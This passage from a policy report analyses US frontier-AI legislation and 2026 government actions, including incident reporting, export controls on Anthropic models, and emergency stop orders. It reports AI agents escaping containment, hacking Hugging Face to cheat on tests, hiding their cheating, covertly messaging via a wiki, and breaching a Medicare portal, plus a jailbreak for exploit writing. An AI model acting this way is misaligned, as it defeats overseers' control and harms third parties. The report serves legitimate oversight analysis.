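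The July bill would let any member of the public, presumably including employees, report a critical safety incident confidentially. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer, but would not have to review reports from the public. Congress should make review compulsory for reports from a developer's staff or contractors. It should also protect people who report a danger they reasonably believe exists, even if they turn out to be wrong, since few employees have all the relevant information. For the same reason, a tip should lead to an inspection before any penalty.

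### What counts as an incident

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. The June draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about the bill. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

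The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the second heading requires harm, so the government could learn from near misses. This matters because the bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If a model helped someone poison 30 people, the attack would not meet that definition, and the developer would have to report it only if it fell under one of the other three headings.

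The bill does not define "loss of control", which is likely to be the most disputed of the four. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A developer could argue that it had not lost control of an agent it could switch off. Even if the breach had counted as a loss of control, the bill would have required OpenAI to tell the US Commerce Department but not the victim.

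A broad definition would fix this but could leave officials with too many trivial reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of California's frontier AI law, lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. One workable approach would be to keep the 72-hour deadline for cases where a model acts on outside systems without permission, and let developers report failed escape attempts in a monthly batch.

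A deadline that starts only when a company has the facts also gives the company a reason not to look too closely. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The FRONTIER Act requires very large developers and their IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but it does not itself require logs of what models do. Without such logs, inspectors may have little evidence to examine after an incident.

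### The public registry

Large developers would also have to register with the Under Secretary, who would publish a list of them. A private company would have to disclose everyone who owns at least 5% of it, while a publicly traded company would have to disclose only owners of at least 50%. Registration would not be a licence, because the Under Secretary could not refuse it.

Officials could use the registry to find out whom to call in an emergency and whether a foreign investor had bought a stake in a company. It would not list models, data centres or training runs. The specific fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, about 1% of the average daily AI spending of a company that spends $1 billion on AI over three years. The bill's general penalty of up to $1 million a day might also apply, but Congress should make that explicit.

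### Reports from data centres and cloud providers

Inspections, audits and incident reports all depend on the regulator knowing that a developer exists. Cloud companies could reveal an unregistered developer, but the FRONTIER Act imposes no duty on them. According to its text, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would only call for proposals on continuous, automated monitoring of AI hardware.

At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 chips 90 days. A law could require a report on any customer that used a tenth of that, or about 3,200 chips for 90 days. This would give the regulator some warning before a training run crossed the threshold, and would still catch a developer that split the work among a few providers. The provider would need to report only the customer's identity, the number of chips and the dates, so it would not have to look at anyone's data. Several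 leading developers own data centres, so the duty should apply to whoever operates the chips, including the developers.

These reports would be poor evidence of what a customer was doing. The same chips can train a model, answer users' questions or run thousands of AI systems that do research, and a bill for chip time looks much the same in each case.

### Finding out about internal use

The engineers in the licensing example start using their model on day 69, and a commission would learn this much sooner from some of these sources than from others.

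| Source | What it could show that the others would probably miss | When it would reveal the internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators | Shortcuts that nobody wrote down | Before it started, since they test the model first |
| IVO | Weak safeguards that the company follows faithfully | Possibly not until a report six months later |
| Annual auditor | Broken promises in the company's framework | Up to a year later |
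| Developer's risk summaries | The company's own view of its internal risks | Normally within three months |
| Incident reports | A particular failure | Only if something went wrong |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Any day, if someone took the risk |
| Compute providers | An unknown developer | They would see busy chips but not the purpose |
| Registry | Who owns the company | Never |

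An IVO's regular report could arrive after the model is on sale, so the Under Secretary should require IVOs to report whenever a developer starts using a much more capable model internally. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would help officials see how much of the research AI is doing, but the Office of Rep. Whitesides says this applies when labs partner with federal evaluators, which a secretive lab could decline to do.

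A developer with huge investments and almost no revenue would be even harder to monitor, because it would stay in the FRONTIER Act's bottom tier. Unless the developer reported an incident, the government would have to rely on an employee coming forward or, if Congress added a reporting requirement, on a report from whoever ran the developer's chips.

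## How the United States vetted models in 2026 without a licensing law

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced two models off the market and delayed the release of a third family. It had no licensing law, so it used a voluntary review programme, a 2018 export law and private requests.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump planned to sign an order on advanced models on 21 May but did not, because he worried that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 2 June he signed a similar one, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified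 tests of hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking would therefore not be reviewed, even if it could help someone make a pathogen.

Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps select. The public gets the model after the partners do, so the total wait could be well over a month.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licensing or preclearance requirement. This means only that the section itself creates no such power, although a White House official later cited the clause as a bar on licensing. Another clause preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used some of that authority.

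### The export controls on Claude

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. According to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026), the company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The rule applied even to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality that evening, so it switched both models off for everyone.

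The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. The technique came from Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same exploit.

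If Anthropic is right, the order withdrew an ability that anyone could still get elsewhere. But the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and officials had other complaints. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that officials said Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously. They also worried that Mythos had gone to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

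After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions on 26 June, while reserving the right to change the list "at any time". The department lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside its evaluators and a large allocation of computing power. These promises probably matter more than the classifier, which mainly blocked something weaker models could already do.

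### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While the controls were in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next release to government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported.

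OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had accepted the limit as the best route to a broad release, but that such a process should not become the long-term default. It also said that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did not reach "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had a green light, and the public launch followed on 9 July. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman did not specify the changes. He thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

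| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's method | Binding export licence requirement | Request |
| When it acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Access in the meantime | Nobody outside Anthropic for two weeks, then more than 100 US institutions (Mythos 5 only) | Around 20 approved companies |
| Time to full release or return | 19 days | 13 days |
| Known changes | New classifier; promises of access, staff and computing power | "Many changes", unspecified |

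### The unpublished framework

The administration said it had completed the voluntary framework by its August deadline, but it decided not to publish the text. On 4 August, officials went through the text with selected companies. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

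During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. In principle, this goes further than a licence that applies only to release, because it would restrict internal use for a month. But officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which could leave months of earlier internal use unreviewed.

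Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that companies could not photograph or scan the final document, so they were essentially working from memory. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean". Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported concern that firms left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but secrecy is much harder to justify for the definitions, the timetable and the names of the officials who decide.

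### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It is a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026).

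The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. Faisal (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that by 31 December each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

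Missing these dates carries no penalty, and a company can meet the first one by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit has not begun. Still, the promises may have more legal force than the accord gives them, because American law forbids companies to deceive their customers and the FTC enforces that law. A company that advertised an audit it never commissioned would be taking a legal risk. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators.

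### What existing laws allow

Lutnick's June letter cited two export powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company that particular exports need a licence because a foreign military-intelligence service might get hold of the item. The June letter applied to every foreign national in the world. The department has fairly regularly used the second power to send letters about chip sales to China, but usually to restrict dealings with specific buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

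The legal case for the order is weakest on remote access, because a Fable 5 user sends questions to a server and never receives the model. The department's export bureau said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau the power over remote access that the department, in its letter, assumed the bureau already had. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

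Even when read broadly, export controls do not stop a company from selling a model to Americans in the United States. The June order had that effect only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. A developer that verified nationality could keep its domestic customers, so a similar order might achieve much less. Export rules also generally exclude software that is freely available to anyone, so they mostly do not cover published model weights.

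The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and demand information from industry. In 2023 President Biden used it to require reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked that executive order in January 2025. A president could use the Act to set up a reporting system or to give government testers priority for computing power. The Act does not clearly let a president forbid a model's release, and most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

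The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the broadest of the three laws. It lets the president declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, then block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. That could cover a Chinese company renting American chips to train a model. The law does not cover a purely domestic sale, and a developer could argue in court that the exemption for "informational materials" applies.

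None of these laws gives officials general power to decide whether a model is safe enough for Americans to use. They are also poorly suited to preventing loss of control, because a model that escapes its developer's supervision is dangerous even if no foreigner has access to it.

### Whether this amounted to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the government was deciding what standards models had to meet, who got early access and when the public could use them. It also argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was voluntary in name only.

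The administration rejects this. In Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official said of GPT-5.6, "No such permission is required or granted," and added that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

The dispute is easy to settle in Anthropic's case, because it was legally required to have a licence from 12 to 30 June. OpenAI's case is less clear. Its wait was legally voluntary, and it might have agreed to a short delay anyway. But it had just seen its main rival lose two products in one evening, and few companies would have tested whether they could refuse, so "voluntary" gives a poor idea of the choice it faced.

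The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but its main concern is abuse. An administration could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election, or hold back a company competing with one the president's family had invested in. Both cases are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to find out if either happened under secret rules.

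### What members of Congress asked

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Jay Obernolte, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked which laws the department relied on and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling an emerging technology. They requested the technical evaluations behind the decision, and asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, what would persuade them to restore access, and who would decide.

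Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August, after the controls had ended (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). They asked how the administration distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, how a company can present evidence or appeal, and what legal authority officials have for changes they request informally while an export control remains possible. The last question applies to OpenAI's "many changes". One of the five, Adam Schiff, later proposed the MONITOR Act.

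The senators also warned that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that the shares of one Chinese AI developer roughly doubled after the June order. This is weak evidence, since many things move a share price, but a hospital that may lose access to its model overnight does have a good reason to keep a downloaded one in reserve, whichever country it comes from.

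### Speed, consistency and accountability

The administration acted quickly. It imposed the controls three days after Anthropic's release and lifted them within three weeks, and it cleared GPT-5.6 in less than two weeks. Few licensing agencies could match that speed, which is a serious argument against a statute. But the speed depended on officials giving a few cases their constant attention. They had no deadline, and the restrictions on Anthropic applied "until further notice". The government had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, but this did little to prevent the crisis.

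The record on consistency is poor. Officials treated a narrow jailbreak as grounds for withdrawing Fable 5. Anthropic believes that standard would halt nearly all new releases if officials applied it to everyone. They also held back GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had placed below its Critical threshold, yet by September OpenAI had released Astra, the first model to reach the company's highest level of hacking risk. There may be a good explanation, such as better safeguards, but there are no published criteria to check it against. The lack of criteria also makes it impossible to rule out retaliation. Just Security reports speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February.

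Accountability was the weakest of the three. The export law exempts the department's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on judicial review, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, not just that a decision was arbitrary. A company that agrees to a request has even less to appeal against. The testers' independence is also in doubt. Staff at CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

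WilmerHale expects congressional oversight to increase in 2027. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena the August framework, the evidence behind the June letter and a list of the changes OpenAI made.

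## Emergency orders, pauses and bans

The export controls of June 2026 were a makeshift way to stop a model. Several bills would replace such improvisation with an explicit power.

### Stopping a model in training or in use

A training run is fairly easy to stop. The developer halts the job, saves the latest checkpoint and can resume from it months later, so the main cost is idle hardware. If the developer in the earlier example left its 50,000 chips idle for 45 days at $2 an hour each, it would waste about $108 million, roughly two-thirds of the cost of the training run.

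A model in use runs in many more places. To shut it down, the developer has to cut off the public, its own engineers, any copies that cloud companies host and any agents partway through a task. Some customers may be hospitals, so a few hours' warning could be safer than an instant shutdown. But an agent attacking someone's network has to stop at once, and the developer has to build the controls for that in advance.

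Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The FRONTIER Act has no explicit duty to maintain a shutdown capability. Congress should add one and require regular drills, because nobody knows whether an unrehearsed shutdown will work.

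### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

Under the July text from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could be narrow, for example excluding one group of users or allowing the model to run only with a particular safeguard.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice first, with a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and promptly afterwards offer the developer the chance to fix the problem. A final order needs a full written finding that sets out the facts and reasons.

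| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 3 | Deadline for sending a copy to Congress |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the hearing decision, if the developer made its request on day 10 |
| 45 | Provisional order expires, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 expires, unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it for up to 90 days |

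This timetable leaves very little room for delay. The Secretary can issue a final order only after the hearing decision and while the provisional order is still in force. If the decision came six days late, the provisional order would have expired, and the Secretary couldn't issue another on the same facts. A developer with a dangerous model would therefore have a reason to delay the hearing. Congress could let the provisional order continue until the decision, with an absolute limit of perhaps 60 days.

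At the hearing, the Secretary has to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. In federal contracting rules, the same phrase means little more than a reasonable belief. The Secretary can also choose the hearing officer, so the department would be reviewing its own decision. Except on constitutional claims, no court could consider the provisional order until there was a final one. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. A company with a harmless model might lose 45 days of sales, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was unavailable in June, before a judge looked at the evidence.

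The bill also gives the Secretary an incentive not to publish methods for technical assessments. A final order must include an assessment only if the department has published methods for making one, so a Secretary who publishes none can issue final orders without an assessment. A deadline for publishing the methods would solve this.

Disobeying an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it might treat a single daily fine as a business expense. Anyone who wilfully violates an order could also face up to ten years in prison, which the company could not treat as an expense.

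Under the FRONTIER Act, the emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another sudden letter on those grounds, though a president could still cite a different reason, such as foreign espionage. The bill also provides that no other law authorises such a restriction unless that law expressly refers to the emergency section, which conflicts with the AI Kill Switch Act. If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, a developer could use this clause to fight a shutdown order from Homeland Security.

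Hashim, Irwin and Ford found that Trahan's November revision would also let the government block dangerous models. Its deadlines and fines, however, could differ from those in the July text.

### What "imminent" means

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A catastrophic risk is *imminent* if it is "present or impending".

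Read literally, this requires only that the risk exist now, even if the harm might be years away. Almost any dangerous model would then qualify, and the word "imminent" would add very little. A judge might instead require evidence that the harm itself is close, in which case the Secretary could seldom act before an attack was under way. Congress should choose between these readings because the scope of the power depends heavily on which one applies. A sensible test would be whether serious harm could plausibly occur before the developer's ordinary safeguards, or the regulator's slower procedures, could prevent it.

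Models in training raise a similar problem. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The model in the licensing example proves unexpectedly capable on day 23, but it doesn't reach 10^26 operations until about day 58. On a literal reading, the Secretary would have to wait five weeks to stop it. A court might read the definition more broadly, since the bill counts a company as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, but an extra clause covering planned compute would remove the doubt.

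### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks criticised the draft's compute threshold. According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), the draft also has a $500 million revenue test and would let courts halt a model for 45 days.

The harm would have to be as large as in the FRONTIER Act, so the objection that the required harm is too large applies to both bills. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the danger would also have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

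The more important difference is that a judge would make the decision under Anthropic's draft. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other department or official could suspend a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) notes that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

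The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim argues that it could therefore make a dangerous model harder to stop than under current law. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

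Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino as saying that the draft put the company's existing policy framework into legislative language and left out some of what the company wanted. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the framework supported a government power to block dangerous models. Mowshowitz accepts that a company may circulate less than its ideal bill, but thinks offering this one as a starting point shows Anthropic would settle for far too little. The promised revision does not clearly change the judge's role, the part of the draft that makes a model hardest to stop.

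Anthropic understandably wants a judge, because it lost two products in one evening over a letter that did not explain the danger. But a judge who gives no weight to the government's scientists would have to settle virology disputes between two sets of experts, possibly during an attack. A better design would let the Secretary stop a model immediately for up to seven days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The judge should weigh the harm from acting against the harm from waiting.

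### The Senate talks

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has been negotiating a separate bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Semafor described it as the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court.

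In mid-September the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government would have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test models, and this position will have more influence in January, when Republicans lose control of the Senate. A power that covers only release would still leave a serious gap, because a model can attack outside systems before it is released.

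### Two breaches and the emergency test

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find answers for their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* puts the number of agents at over a thousand, while LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* puts it at 700. The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

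If the model was above the compute threshold, the conduct was clearly of the kind covered by the FRONTIER Act, since agents that had evaded control carried out a cyberattack. It is much harder to establish that the scale of harm would have met the Act's test. The theft of test answers was unlikely to kill anyone, but the Secretary would only have to show a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Agents that break into a secure company to pass a test might break into a hospital to finish some other task. OpenAI could answer that its agents targeted Hugging Face because the answers were there, and that nothing suggested they would attack a hospital.

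A narrow provisional order would probably have been defensible in the first few days. The Secretary could have barred OpenAI from running those agents on any machine with a route to the internet until it understood how they had escaped. A final order would have been much harder to justify, because OpenAI could probably have repaired its test environment within 45 days, and the Secretary must rescind an order once the danger has passed.

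The June breach of the Australian Medicare portal would not have met the test. The bill does not require the victims to be American, and breaking into a government system could count as a cyberattack. But Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor, according to Information Age, and it is hard to see how the breach could have caused 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. By September, when Australian officials learned of the breach, the Secretary would have needed evidence that the model was still dangerous, beyond what it had done in June.

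LawAI lists two more admissions by OpenAI, that its agents had taken over a German wiki to use as a covert message board and that they had leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images. Because the bill's test is harm from a single incident, a series of small breaches never counts as a catastrophe, though it makes a large breach more foreseeable. *Congress moves at tech pace* says the government could see a lot but "still only act on large events".

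After Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own, Trahan called for hearings and said, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," CFO Dive reported. But the emergency power in Trahan's bill would do little about most such breaches. Congress could add a smaller power that lets the regulator respond to any serious loss of control by suspending the specific test or tool involved for up to 14 days, without having to predict mass casualties.

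| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they would have to show | Could they have acted after the Hugging Face breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Probably, but only with a narrow provisional order |
| Anthropic draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Same scale of harm, from a shorter list of causes | Probably not |
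| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | System can cause catastrophic harm | Possibly, if the ability to cause harm is enough |
| Senate talks | Government, subject to challenge in court | Model is unsafe to release | No, because a release power does not cover internal tests |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New federal agency | Nothing, while the pause lasts | The pause would already have stopped advanced development |

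### The Sanders–Casar pause and ban

Emergency powers let development continue until an official finds a reason to stop it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would instead pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models, according to the summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Superintelligence would remain illegal after the pause ended.

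Sanders argues that if the leaders of AI companies admit they are losing control of a dangerous technology, "it is irresponsible for society to allow them to move forward". He also objects to a handful of technology billionaires deciding humanity's future, Axios reports. The case for stopping by default is strongest when the risk is loss of control. An emergency order works only if someone notices the danger in time and the system can still be switched off. A superintelligence might make both impossible, so on this view regulators would be too late if they waited for evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

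The definition is the bill's weakest part. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, or how many tasks count as a broad range. OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to be considered artificial general intelligence. If Astra meets the definition, the new agency would have to supervise the destruction of a product already on sale.

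The other part of the definition covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. This is much closer to what most people fear but also much harder to test, because evaluators cannot run a realistic trial of a coup. A workable ban would need to name measurable warning signs, such as a system's ability to copy itself to outside servers and evade shutdown.

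A company that broke the pause or the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the government dissolves it. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Penalties this severe should deter executives, but they make a vague definition more dangerous, because an engineer could face prison over a disagreement about what counts as a broad range of tasks. If a company were dissolved, the court would also have to keep its model weights out of the sale of its assets.

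The pause has no fixed end date. A president who opposed AI could prolong it by leaving the agency without a director, and Congress could prolong it by withholding funding. The public would meanwhile go without better medical and security tools. A pause also needs an exemption for repairs, since these can require training. Anthropic, for example, fixed the Fable 5 jailbreak by training a new classifier. But a broad exemption for safety work would let companies continue much of their ordinary research by calling it safety work.

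Even a well-enforced pause on training might not stop progress, because companies could keep using existing models to look for better methods. If efficiency continued to improve at the rate Epoch AI estimated, a developer that resumed training after two years would need only an eighth of the compute for the same performance, and its first new model could be far more capable than its last. The agency would have to limit that increase in capability when the pause ended, or restrict research during the pause as well.

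On balance, a pause with an open-ended trigger is a poor substitute for a working licensing system, but it could be a reasonable temporary measure until one is in place. Congress could limit the pause to training runs above a set size and to automated AI research, and require a vote to extend it beyond a year. Developers would still be unable to use the time before the rules take effect to build a system the rules are meant to prevent, which is the main advantage of the sponsors' proposal.

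### What a stop order cannot undo

The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It would also cover modified versions of the model and, normally, models developed after the order that are trained largely on the original model's outputs. This would stop a company from evading a ban by renaming the model or quickly distilling a replacement.

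An emergency order against the developer would not bind other people who had already downloaded the weights. It could make the developer take down the download page, which would slow the spread, but other sites could keep sharing the file. An order against an open model is therefore most useful the day before publication. The bill treats the release of a model's weights as a substantial modification, which requires a public report by the time of release. A report published with the weights would come too late, so for open models the government should receive it at least 30 days before release.

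A thief who has stolen the weights will ignore the order. The order could even make theft easier if the developer moved its security staff to other projects during the suspension. The bill recognises storage as a source of catastrophic risk, but its emergency power covers only development, deployment and internal use. The Secretary could make further use conditional on better security, but that would achieve little if the developer had decided to shelve the model. Congress should extend the emergency power to storage so that an order can require the developer to keep a suspended model secure.

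Research is just as hard to reverse. Suppose the Secretary stops the model in the licensing example after the company's engineers have used it for three months to design a successor. The engineers will remember what they learned, and code the model wrote may be running throughout the company. A successor that uses the model's ideas but was not trained on its outputs would fall outside the order unless the Secretary named that successor too.

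A model that has copied itself to outside servers would be the worst case. The kill switch would stop the model on the developer's machines, but the copy would keep running. Officials would have to find the servers and persuade their owners, or a foreign government, to turn them off.

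## What nuclear, drug and aviation regulators show

In October 2026 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for an AI approval system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Three months earlier Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, had ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Nuclear and aviation regulators, which also make companies wait for permission, are other possible models. All three have records long enough to show what burdens approval imposes and where it fails.

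### Nuclear reactors

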